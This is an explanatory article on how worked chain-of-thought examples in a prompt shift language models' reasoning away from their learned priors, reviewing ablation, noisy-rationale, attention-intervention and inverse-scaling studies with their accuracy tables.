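# Chain-of-thought demonstrations in the prompt: when worked examples steer a language model's reasoning away from its learned priors

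## What demonstrations and priors are, and how one acts on the other

A chain-of-thought demonstration is a solved problem, with its reasoning written out, placed in a prompt before the question a language model has to answer. The model tends to write steps like those in the example and end with an answer in the same form. Training leaves the model with tendencies towards certain methods and answers, which are called its prior. The default answer is the one the prior favours when the prompt contains no demonstrations. Sometimes the demonstrations conflict with the prior and the model follows the demonstrations, which is called an override.

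### Next-token prediction and learning from the prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train these models, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

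P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To produce a reply, the software picks the next token from the model's distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Everything already in the text affects what comes next, whether the user or the model wrote it. A demonstration affects the reply only by being part of the text on which the model conditions.

This is usually called in-context learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the term standard in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They compared prompts with no demonstrations (zero-shot), with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2% across the three settings. Few-shot now usually means a handful of demonstrations, and many-shot means dozens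 to hundreds. Demonstrations don't change the model's weights, so their effect ends with the prompt. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task this way or recognises one it met in training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition and treats in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pre-training.

An answer-only demonstration gives a question and its answer. A reasoned demonstration puts a rationale between the two, meaning the written steps that lead from one to the other. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced few-shot prompts of this kind in January 2022. They had a forerunner in the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, which, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), held intermediate computations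 and mostly concerned programs. In May 2022 Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that a model will write out steps with no demonstration at all if the prompt ends in "Let's think step by step". This is zero-shot chain of thought. They compared the options on OpenAI's text-davinci-002, using two sets of arithmetic word problems:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
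|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight answer-only demonstrations | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight reasoned demonstrations | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Most of the gain came from writing steps at all, and the reasoned demonstrations added 14 points on one set and 8 on the other. These figures are from 2022, before reasoning models appeared at the end of 2024. Those models write a long chain of thought before every answer and, as Lambert notes, no longer need the phrase. The table also covers only problems where the ordinary method is right, so it doesn't show what happens when a demonstration and a prior conflict.

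### A question with two answers

Take the instruction "View number as text. Do not perform computation", and then a request for the first digit of 998+109. Arithmetic gives 998+109 = 1107, so for a model that adds out of habit the default answer is 1. Under the instruction, 998+109 is only a row of seven characters, and its first digit is 9. The puzzle comes from an experiment by Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, where it served as the worked example. Here it is the question the model must answer, and the demonstrations use other numbers:

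| Prompt | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | View number as text. Do not perform computation. Question: What is the first digit of 998+109? Answer: |
| One answer-only demonstration | View number as text. Do not perform computation. Question: What is the first digit of 752+391? Answer: 7. Question: What is the first digit of 998+109? Answer: |
| One reasoned demonstration | View number as text. Do not perform computation. Question: What is the first digit of 752+391? Answer: Read as text, 752+391 is a row of characters, and there is nothing to add. The row begins with 7. So the answer is 7. Question: What is the first digit of 998+109? Answer: |

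How much a demonstration shows depends on its numbers. Since 752+391 = 1143, adding would give 1 and reading the first digit of the first number gives 7, so the demonstration rules out addition. With 312+45, both methods give 3, and the demonstration would not show which to use. The answer 7 is still ambiguous, because it is also the first digit of the larger number. The larger-number rule also matches reading on 998+109, where both give 9. All three methods give different answers on 347+912, where reading gives 3, the larger-number rule gives 9, and addition gives 1. A rationale removes the ambiguity by naming the operation.

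### Where a demonstration acts

Write X for the demonstrations, q for the question (with its instruction), r for the rationale the model writes and a for its final answer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, split the probability of a response into two factors:

P(r, a | X, q) = P(r | X, q) · P(a | X, q, r)

This is the next-token product again, with the tokens of the rationale in one group and those of the answer in the other. The method of Kojima and colleagues ran the two factors as separate steps. A first prompt obtained the reasoning, and a second prompt fed question and reasoning back to the model to obtain the answer. Different rationales can end in the same answer, so the total probability of an answer is a sum over all of them:

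P(a | X, q) = Σᵣ P(r | X, q) · P(a | X, q, r)

X appears in both factors, so a demonstration can change the reasoning, the step from reasoning to answer, or both. In the puzzle, without a demonstration, the model starts by adding 998 and 109. With the reasoned demonstration, it starts by treating them as characters, which leads almost directly to the answer 9. If the demonstration changed only the answer step, the model might write that the total is 1107 and then answer 9, because the answer in every demonstration was the first character. When the model writes no rationale, as after an answer-only demonstration, the demonstration can act only on P(a | X, q).

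Yang and colleagues tried to separate the two by corrupting one part of the demonstrations at a time, on open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. On a task that asks whether a coin still shows heads after a series of flips, accuracy fell steeply as they added demonstrations with sound reasoning and reversed answers, but hardly changed with demonstrations that had faulty reasoning and correct answers. On GSM8K and a set of date problems, either kind of corruption cut accuracy by about half at 40 demonstrations. The coin result is consistent with an effect on the answer step, which is plausible when the only possible answers are yes and no. But accuracy measures only final answers, so identifying which factor changed requires holding the rationale fixed and seeing what the model concludes from it.

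How much a change in the reasoning is worth depends on how tightly the answer follows from it. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the model's first step follows the demonstrated method with probability p and otherwise falls back on addition. Suppose the final answer is right with probability 0.95 in the one case and 0.05 in the other. Then

accuracy = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.90p

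With p = 0.1, accuracy is 0.14. A demonstration that raises p to 0.8 raises accuracy to 0.77. The whole gain comes from the model starting in the right place more often, since its chance of finishing correctly is still 0.95 from a right start and 0.05 from a wrong one.

Real models recover from a bad start more often than this. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions that two small reasoning models had written to competition mathematics problems. They deleted the sentences that revealed the answer and used the rest as the first step of a new chain of thought. They left this step intact in one version and changed its resulting number by 1 or 10 in the other. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time after the intact step and 28.5% after the altered one, and Qwen3-8B did so 71.4% and 37.0% of the time. With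 these figures in the formula above, the same rise in p from 0.1 to 0.8 would raise accuracy from 0.35 to 0.82 for the first model and from 0.40 to 0.65 for Qwen3-8B. The comparison is loose, because this "first step" was nearly a whole solution and its error was a wrong number, whereas the puzzle involves a wrong method.

The position of an error in the chain also seems to affect whether it reaches the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), errors carried through to the answer in 33.5% of cases when they occurred early in the chain, 27.4% in the middle and 22.5% late, though task difficulty was the main factor behind these differences.

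### Three kinds of prior

The prior in the 998+109 puzzle is a habitual method. Researchers also use "prior" for beliefs about the world and for preferences among answer labels, and a result about one kind of prior need not hold for the others.

A habitual method is an approach triggered by a problem's surface features. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the solver only has to count days. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. The better the models had memorised a riddle,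 the worse they did on its altered version. The prompts contained no demonstrations and the models ran without extended reasoning, so these figures reflect the prior alone. Extended reasoning does not reliably prevent such errors. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) documents reasoning models that keep to familiar solution patterns when the user's instructions call for something else.

A belief about the world is different because it can be true or false. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such beliefs with physical formulas. How far a beam bends, for example, depends much more on its depth than on its width. They gave five models numerical examples in which depth and width were equal, so the examples could not show which input did what. The models' predictions followed the names of the inputs, and swapping the two names tended to reverse the predictions.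 They then replaced examples with ones that contradicted the names. On a scale where +1 means that predictions follow the names and −1 means the opposite, the median fell from 0.89 to only −0.24 when all five examples contradicted the names. With neutral names, it fell from 0 to −0.86. They also calculated a "prior weight", which is 0 if the names have no effect and 1 if the examples have none. It ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, even though the models are from the same period.

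A model can favour one answer label for reasons unrelated to the subject. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, had small open models complete sentences about a coin flip, phrased 50 ways, and every model favoured "heads". When the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, models without instruction training still gave "heads" a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Example flips worked better. As few as three brought Llama-3.1-8B's predictions much closer to the correct distribution, although even 100 did not make them match it fully.

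"Prior" is a term from Bayesian statistics, in which Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. With demonstrations as the evidence, the rule often describes the outcome well. Gupta and colleagues found roughly Bayesian shifts once they gave older flips less weight, and Ma and colleagues found a good match in four of their five models. The rule is less accurate when models have to state their probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared stated probabilities with exact calculations and found that models generally broke Bayes' rule without reasoning, and came much closer to it when they could reason and run code. It seems safer to treat a prior as a measured tendency than as a stored belief that the model updates by rule.

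The kinds of prior also tend to enter the factorisation at different points. A habitual method mostly shapes P(r | X, q), because it determines which steps the model writes. A label preference acts on the answer itself. A belief can serve as a premise in the rationale or affect the answer directly. One wrong answer rarely shows which kind is at work. A model that answers 1 for 998+109 may have added the numbers, or it may favour the digit 1. Asking about 347+215 helps to separate the two. Adding gives 562, and so 5, while reading off the first digit gives 3. An answer of 1 would point to a label preference.

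## Which parts of a worked example the model takes up

A worked example contains specific numbers or names, wording, an order of steps and a method. Any of these could influence the reasoning the model writes. To find out which do, researchers run ablation studies, in which they corrupt one part of the examples, leave the rest unchanged and measure how much accuracy falls.

### Three ways to break a rationale

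*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) splits a rationale into two components. Bridging objects are the items the reasoning uses to reach the answer, such as numbers and equations in arithmetic or people and places in factual questions. Language templates are the words around them, which explain how one object leads to the next. In "together they had 32 + 42 = 74", the equation is a bridging object and "together they had" is a template.

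A rationale is valid if its steps follow logically and lead to the answer. Its objects are relevant if they come from the question, and its language is relevant if it concerns the same things and works towards what the question asks. A rationale is coherent if no step depends on a later one. The table gives slightly shortened rationales that break each property in turn for one problem from the study: Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. How many are left?

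| Version | Rationale |
|---|---|
| Intact | Together they had 32 + 42 = 74. They ate 35, so 74 − 35 = 39 are left. |
| Invalid | The sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. Since 10 + 35 = 45, they had 45 − 6 = 39 left. |
| Irrelevant objects | Together they had 19 + 31 = 50. They ate 29, so 50 − 29 = 21 are left. |
| Irrelevant language | Patricia will donate 32 inches of hair and wants to keep 42, so she needs 32 + 42 = 74. She has 35, so it must grow 74 − 35 = 39. |
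| Incoherent objects | Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister had 32. Together they had 74 − 35 = 39. They ate 35, so 42 are left. The answer is 39. |
| Incoherent language | After eating 32, they had 42 left. At first Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister had 35. Together they had 74 − 35 = 39. |

In the invalid version the first subtraction is correct but useless, and the 6 comes from nowhere.

### The 2022 ablation study

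Wang and colleagues used eight demonstrations for GSM8K's word problems and four for Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining several facts. Their main model was text-davinci-002. They repeated the tests on its successor, text-davinci-003, on Google's PaLM, and on Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on worked reasoning for both kinds of task. The GSM8K columns show the percentage of correct answers, and the Bamboogle column shows an F1 score, which also credits partly correct answers.

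| Demonstrations | davinci-002, GSM8K | davinci-002, Bamboogle | davinci-003, GSM8K | PaLM, GSM8K | Flan-PaLM, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 15.4 | 20.6 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Intact rationales | 48.5 | 45.2 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 39.4 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Incoherent objects | 35.8 | 37.4 | 50.4 | 33.5 | 65.8 |
| Irrelevant objects | 27.5 | 34.0 | 47.2 | 21.2 | 64.6 |
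| Incoherent language | 25.8 | 32.1 | 41.9 | 21.9 | 63.9 |
| Irrelevant language | 32.8 | 29.4 | 51.8 | 20.4 | 64.9 |
| Both incoherent | 23.1 | 33.8 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0 | 23.9 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

With invalid rationales, text-davinci-002 kept 81% of the GSM8K accuracy it had with intact ones. That figure slightly overstates how much the invalid rationales helped, because the model already scored 15.4% without any rationale. Intact rationales added 33 points to that baseline, and invalid ones added 24, or about 73% as much.

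The model did not reproduce the invalid logic. When it answered correctly after invalid demonstrations, its steps were almost always sound, and when it answered incorrectly, it made the same types of mistakes as after intact demonstrations. On 196 GSM8K questions, only one of the two prompts led to the right answer, and in 62 of those cases it was the prompt with invalid demonstrations.

The model did reproduce the other flaws. When both components were irrelevant, accuracy fell below the answer-only level, and 15 of the 20 rationales that Wang and colleagues inspected had nothing to do with the question. Many were about cats and dogs, or passengers on buses. When the language in the demonstrations was incoherent, 14 of 20 rationales were incoherent too. Scrambling the numbers did less harm than scrambling the sentences.

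The loss from irrelevant objects may come partly from wrong answers in the demonstrations. Replacing the numbers also changed the final answer, from 39 to 21 in the Leah example, whereas the invalid and incoherent arithmetic rationales still ended in 39.

### Why invalid rationales kept most of the benefit

An invalid rationale of this kind still starts from the facts in the question, calculates in steps, builds each step on the last and ends with an answer. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models had mostly learned to reason during pretraining, and that demonstrations elicit this skill by showing what the output should look like. The results for Flan-PaLM fit that account, since it had already trained on such tasks and its GSM8K accuracy stayed between 63.8% and 65.8% whichever part of the rationales the researchers broke.

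The results of Kojima and colleagues are consistent with this. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 scored about as well with their zero-shot prompt (40.7%) as with the invalid demonstrations (39.5%). The two studies used different samples of questions, but valid reasoning in the demonstrations seems to have added only another 8 or 9 points.

However, the prompts contained no wrong method that the model could adopt. In Leah's problem, the invalid rationale subtracts 6 for no reason. Another starts with 3 cars and 2 more cars, calculates 3 × 2 = 6, and then 6 − 1 = 5. Each arithmetic demonstration goes wrong in its own way, and seven of the eight end in the correct answer. Those seven answers fit ordinary arithmetic but no shared error. A model would therefore write ordinary arithmetic whether it learned from the demonstrations or ignored their logic, so the study can't show which happened. It shows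 that a model can do familiar tasks without valid examples, but not whether valid examples can teach it something that conflicts with its prior.

Wang and colleagues limited their conclusion to the tasks they tested, and called for tests on tasks where models have less prior knowledge. They also offered a less favourable reading of their result, in which the task was to write invalid steps like those in the prompt and the models failed it, perhaps because they relied too much on their priors.

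The correct final answers may also have mattered on their own. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) gave models a worked solution to the same question they had to answer, with correct steps but a wrong final line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, while Qwen 2.5-32B did so in about 1%. A demonstration solves a different question, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it is a reason to keep the final answer fixed when testing whether the steps matter, at least with small models.

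### Noisy rationales

Addition in base nine is a better test, because models usually add in base ten. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, so the number thirteen is written 14, meaning one nine and four ones. To add 86 and 57, a solver adds 6 + 7 = 13, writes 4 and carries 1, then adds 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, writes 5 and carries 1, which gives 154.

Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, inserted extra steps into demonstrations of this and other tasks. Some steps were irrelevant, such as a statement that Earth has five oceans, and others were inaccurate, such as 5 + 9 = 14, which is right in base ten but wrong in base nine. The original steps and the correct answer stayed in place. Light noise meant about 2 extra steps in an arithmetic rationale of 8, and heavy noise about 6. The table gives GPT-3.5's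 accuracy in percent, with three demonstrations in every column but the first. In the command tasks, the model translates an instruction such as "turn around right" into a sequence of actions.

| Task | No demonstrations | Clean | Irrelevant steps, light to heavy | Inaccurate steps, light to heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2 | 46.4 | 39.3 to 26.6 | 23.2 to 6.0 |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5 | 23.9 | 19.1 to 10.7 | 14.0 to 3.6 |
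| Commands, same length | 8.8 | 32.7 | 28.1 to 23.0 | 29.1 to 22.7 |
| Commands, longer | 0.0 | 9.2 | 6.3 to 6.0 | 7.0 to 6.0 |
| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 44.3 to 41.4 | 36.7 to 28.3 |

Clean demonstrations raised GPT-3.5's base-nine accuracy from 7.2% to 46.4%, so the model got something from them that it didn't produce by default. This could still be elicitation, since texts about number bases were surely in its training data. But the content of the steps mattered much more here. A high level of inaccurate steps cancelled the whole gain, and accuracy fell from 11.3% with one such demonstration to 5.7% with five. Gemini-Pro reached 88.0% with clean base-nine demonstrations, but its accuracy fell by 66.8 points with a medium level of inaccurate steps.

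Familiarity with the task can't fully explain the difference from the 2022 study. GPT-3.5 answered 40% of the family questions correctly without demonstrations, and inaccurate steps in the demonstrations still lowered that to 28.3%. On GSM8K itself, Yang and colleagues saw accuracy fall by about half with 40 faulty rationales. One possible reason for the difference is that the errors Zhou and colleagues used were easier to imitate. They appeared in a similar form in every demonstration, between correct steps. A model that learns to insert a stray sum can easily carry its result into the next step.

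Zhou and colleagues also paired each demonstration's question with the rationale and answer from a different demonstration. This made the numbers in the rationale irrelevant by the definition above, but base-nine accuracy fell only from 46.4% to 45.5%. Every base-nine sum follows the same procedure, so a rationale for the wrong sum still shows the correct procedure. On the family questions, which vary more, the swap lowered accuracy by 7 points, to slightly below the level without demonstrations.

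The finding that bad steps do more harm than wrong answers has some theoretical support. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, Cui, He and colleagues (2024) analysed a very small network, a single layer of linear attention, which predicts an intermediate value z from an input x and then a final value y. Random errors in the demonstrated x or z raised the network's expected prediction error more than random errors in y. Real language models are much more complicated, and errors in demonstrations need not be random. In Yang and colleagues' coin-flip task, reversed answers did more damage than faulty reasoning.

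### Wrong rationales marked as wrong

An incorrect rationale can be useful if the prompt labels it as incorrect. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four demonstrations, each with a correct explanation followed by one headed "Wrong Explanation". GSM8K accuracy rose from 69.2% with correct explanations alone to 76.0% when the wrong explanation was invalid, and to about 80% when it was irrelevant or incoherent. They automated the method with a program that finds the numbers, equations and names in a correct rationale and shuffles them. This raised accuracy by 4 to 16 points on all seven benchmarks they tried.

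Contrastive prompts, which pair wrong and right solutions, are longer than ordinary ones, and this could explain some of the gain. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, controlled for length by adding six more ordinary demonstrations to the comparison prompt. Across seven models, the contrastive prompts still did better in more than 80% of comparisons. But most of these comparisons involved judging or correcting a solution, where seeing mistakes is directly useful. For solving new problems, the average advantage over the standard eight reasoned demonstrations was only 1.6 points.

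It isn't clear whether the prompt should also explain the mistake. Alazraki and colleagues found that prompts without explanations did better in 88% of cases. Cui and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-3.5-Turbo. On a task of tracking objects as people swap them, accuracy was 56.5% with correct rationales alone, 57.6% with unexplained wrong ones added, and 61.2% with explanations as well. On date problems, adding unexplained errors did not improve accuracy. Cui and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand, whereas Alazraki and colleagues had GPT-4 generate theirs, which may account for part of the disagreement.

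Zhou and colleagues placed a clean base-nine demonstration beside the noisy ones to give the model a contrast, which raised average accuracy under inaccurate steps from 13.1% to 33.2%. Their own method reached 53.7%. In it, the model first rewrote each noisy rationale on the pattern of the clean one, and a filter removed rewrites that changed the answer. The model then solved the question several times and took the most common result. Voting without the rewriting reached only 18.5%, so most of the improvement came from cleaning up the demonstrations.

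### Single tokens that derail the reasoning

Even a correct demonstration can lead a model to a wrong answer. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in which Mary has 6 jars of sprinkles, each jar decorates 8 cupcakes, and a pan holds 12. She needs 6 × 8 / 12 = 4 pans. The demonstration was about jars that held 160 quarters each. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began its solution with 6 × 160 = 960 sprinkles and arrived at 10 pans. With a different demonstration, it answered correctly.

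Such effects are easy to miss in overall scores. Yan and colleagues tried 45 demonstrations, one at a time, on the GSM8K test set, and accuracy varied by only about 4 points. But for 85% of the questions, whether the model answered correctly depended on which demonstration was in the prompt.

Yan and colleagues traced the problem to attention, the mechanism a model uses to combine information from different tokens. In each layer, a token's internal representation takes in information from itself and the tokens before it, in proportions called attention weights, which add up to 1. A token that has taken in a lot of context might represent "160 quarters in each of Jenn's jars", while one that has taken in little represents something closer to just "160". They found that tokens with little context could directly influence the next word and make it wrong.

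Their remedy, Few-shot Attention Intervention, works while the model is writing:

1. For each token in the demonstration, average its attention weight on itself over all the attention heads in the layer. Heads are parallel units that each compute their own weights.
2. Compare this average with a threshold of λ/i, where i is the token's position in the demonstration and λ is a setting, equal to 1 in the main experiments. If a token spread its attention evenly over everything up to its own position, its weight on itself would be 1/i. For the 20th token, the threshold is therefore 0.05.
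3. If the average is above the threshold, treat the token as isolated, and set to zero the attention that the word being generated pays to it.
4. Repeat the check in every layer, always sparing the first token of the prompt, which models use as a resting place for spare attention.

On Llama-3-8B, the intervention affected about 16% of the tokens in a GSM8K demonstration, most often equals signs and other mathematical symbols. Accuracy rose from 40.9% to 46.9% on AQuA, a gain of 15 questions out of 254 on algebra, and by less than a point on GSM8K. The 70-billion-parameter version gained 0.4 points on AQuA and nothing on GSM8K, so the problem may shrink as models grow.

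Yan and colleagues examined 180 errors on questions that the model answered correctly with most other demonstrations. Only 17 contained information copied from the demonstration, while 41 were miscalculations, 57 had faulty steps and 65 were repetitive output. They attributed about 60% of the errors to distraction, but the share among ordinary errors is probably lower because they had picked cases where the demonstration seemed to be at fault.

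They also tried cutting off all attention from the word being generated to the demonstration. This suppressed the distraction, but the model less often gave its reasoning before the answer, and its accuracy fell on questions it had always got right. The demonstration's useful influence also passes through this direct attention, so the intervention has to be selective.

### What models copy, and how reliably

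Models copy the form of demonstrations most reliably. They write out steps when the demonstrations do, and they pick up the subject and the order of the sentences, even when the subject is wrong or the order makes no sense. Similarly, in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), models trained on incorrect solutions gained almost as much in mathematics as models trained on correct ones. According to work cited in *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), demonstrations may contribute little besides form for powerful recent models.

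Models sometimes carry over particular numbers, phrases and procedures from a worked example. A procedure is easiest to copy when the new problem needs the same steps with different numbers, as in base-nine addition, but the model then copies the procedure's errors too. Close resemblance also encourages models to copy material that doesn't fit the new problem. Wang, Liang and colleagues found that reasoning models sometimes repeated steps almost word for word from a similar problem. Yan and colleagues' attention intervention likewise helped more when the demonstrations resembled the question than when they were random.

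Models seldom copy invalid logic when they have a working method of their own and the errors follow no pattern. They also often fail to adopt a good strategy that needs adapting. In one case from Wang, Liang and colleagues, a demonstration handled a seating rule by listing every pair of neighbours the rule excluded. The new problem had sixteen chairs and did not allow three occupied seats in a row. The same strategy would have worked with triples instead of pairs, but the model made no list and solved the problem as if no two people could sit side by side.

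## Tasks where one worked example overturns a misleading default

Larger language models usually outperform smaller ones, but on some tasks they do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. It often means that further training has strengthened a wrong default answer. These tasks are useful for testing demonstrations because researchers know in advance which answer the prior favours and can see when a demonstration overrides it.

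*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for such tasks. Eleven of its 99 submissions won prizes. People find the winning tasks easy, and crowd workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. The table paraphrases one example from each of four tasks.

| Task | Example | Right answer | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
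| Redefine | The prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. | 4 | 3 |
| Memo Trap | The model must finish "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quote ends in "heavy". | heavy | fonder |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | Six symbols alternate between A and B but must end unexpectedly. The first five are A, B, A, B, A. | A | B |
| Modus Tollens | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Is it correct to conclude that he has no pet? | Yes | No |

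### The distractor-task hypothesis

Wei and colleagues, whose study supplied the 998+109 puzzle, suggest that each prize task contains an easier "distractor task" with a different answer. One question in Negation QA, another prize task, is "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. A small model can't handle the question and guesses. A mid-sized model connects beagles with dogs but misses the "not", so it picks "dog" and does worse than chance. A large enough model takes the "not" into account. As models grow, accuracy therefore falls and then rises, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. PaLM scored 43.7%, 46.3%, 29.0% and 40.0% on this task at 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so even the largest version was below the 50% expected from guessing.

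McKenzie and colleagues use this explanation for only four of the eleven tasks. They attribute Redefine and Memo Trap to memorised text that outweighs the instruction, and Modus Tollens to imitation of a logical error that people often make. Wei and colleagues call their account speculative and did not test it. Fascendini and colleagues found that models did worse on the altered version of a riddle they had memorised well, which offers some indirect support if recalling the familiar solution counts as the distractor task.

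### One demonstration on PaLM

Wei and colleagues ran all eleven tasks on the four sizes of PaLM, the largest of which was trained with about 4.5 times as much compute as any model in the original contest. With the contest's own prompts, one task improved with size, six were U-shaped and four stayed inverse. Those four were Redefine; Pattern Matching Suppression; Into the Unknown, in which the model picks the new fact that would help to explain an event; and Prompt Injection, in which it must ignore a command planted in the text. Only Redefine got worse with every increase in size, so "inverse" is a loose label here.

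They then placed one demonstration before each question. A "varying" demonstration was another question drawn at random from the same dataset, with its answer. A "fixed" demonstration was a single handwritten example used for the whole task, with either an answer alone or an answer and a rationale. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Demonstration | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
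| Redefine | None | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| | Answer-only, varying | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| | Answer-only, fixed | 69.3 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| | Reasoned, fixed | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| Memo Trap | None | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| | Answer-only, varying | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| | Answer-only, fixed | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| | Reasoned, fixed | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
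| Pattern Matching Suppression | None | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | Answer-only, varying | 2.7 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 24.4 |
| | Answer-only, fixed | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| | Reasoned, fixed | 1.8 | 87.1 | 42.0 | 52.2 |
| Modus Tollens | None | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| | Answer-only, varying | 100.0 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 50.5 |
| | Answer-only, fixed | 100.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 78.4 |
| | Reasoned, fixed | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.99 |

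With one varying answer-only demonstration, scaling curves on all four inverse-scaling tasks became U-shaped or flat, and the largest model improved on each task. The choice of example mattered on Pattern Matching Suppression, where the largest model scored 24.4% with varying examples and 0.2% with a fixed one. The fixed example was a row of six asterisks and five @ signs, with another asterisk as the correct ending. The answer alone gives little indication of why the row should end that way. Accuracy rose to 52.2% when the example included the rationale that a sixth @ would be predictable.

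Wei and colleagues list four tasks on which the rationale made accuracy rise steadily with model size: Redefine, Pattern Matching Suppression, Into the Unknown and Negation QA. But in their figures, the 8-billion-parameter model did far better on Pattern Matching Suppression than the two larger ones. Accuracy on Memo Trap also peaks before the largest size, at 90.4%, and then drops to 82.5%.

On Redefine, the rationale raised the accuracy of the largest model by only 6 points over the same example without it, and had almost no effect at 62 billion parameters. The curve rises mainly because the smallest model lost more than 20 points. At its best, the largest model only matched what the smallest had scored with no demonstration. One possible reason is that Redefine mixes different kinds of redefinition, so a rationale about reading "998+109" as text gives little guidance when π means 462.

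The Modus Tollens result looks better than it is, because the right answer to every question in the dataset is "Yes". A model that always outputs "Yes" scores 100%, which is presumably how the smallest model got a perfect score without a demonstration. The rationale still had some effect, since the 8-billion-parameter model scored zero with the varying answer-only demonstrations, which also all ended in "Yes". Near-perfect accuracy after a rationale could mean that the models applied the logical rule, or that they imitated an argument that ends in "Yes". Distinguishing the two would require adding invalid arguments, for which the right answer is "No".

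The largest model's scores on six other tasks are below. The contest prompts for Hindsight Neglect, Resisting Correction and Repetitive Algebra already contained several solved examples, so the demonstration added for these tasks was a complete prompt of this kind with its answer.

| Task | Nothing added | Answer-only, fixed | Reasoned, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation QA | 40.0 | 61.7 | 89.0 |
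| Into the Unknown | 36.7 | 47.5 | 83.4 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 88.3 | 86.7 | 97.1 |
| Resisting Correction (repeat a sentence with its mistakes) | 82.7 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 90.6 | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| Sig Figs (round to significant figures) | 59.9 | 72.8 | 32.5 |

Across the ten tasks with accuracy figures, the rationale raised the largest model's accuracy on seven, made no real difference on one and clearly lowered accuracy on two, including a 40-point drop on Sig Figs.

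### A change of scoring between the two conditions

Wei and colleagues scored the model's answers differently depending on whether the demonstrations included a rationale. Without a rationale, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options and took the most probable option as its answer. With a rationale, the model wrote freely, and its answer counted as correct only if the words after "So the answer is" exactly matched the right option.

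A model that understands nothing still gets about half of the two-option questions right under the option method, but it can get almost none right under free writing because it may never produce a usable answer. This is probably why the smallest model fell from 55.1% to 4.5% on Memo Trap and from 96.1% to 0.8% on Resisting Correction. Wei and colleagues attribute such drops to small models' limited ability to write out reasoning. Either way, a low score at the smallest size makes accuracy appear to rise with scale, so the "improves with size" results are weaker evidence than the accuracy of the large models.

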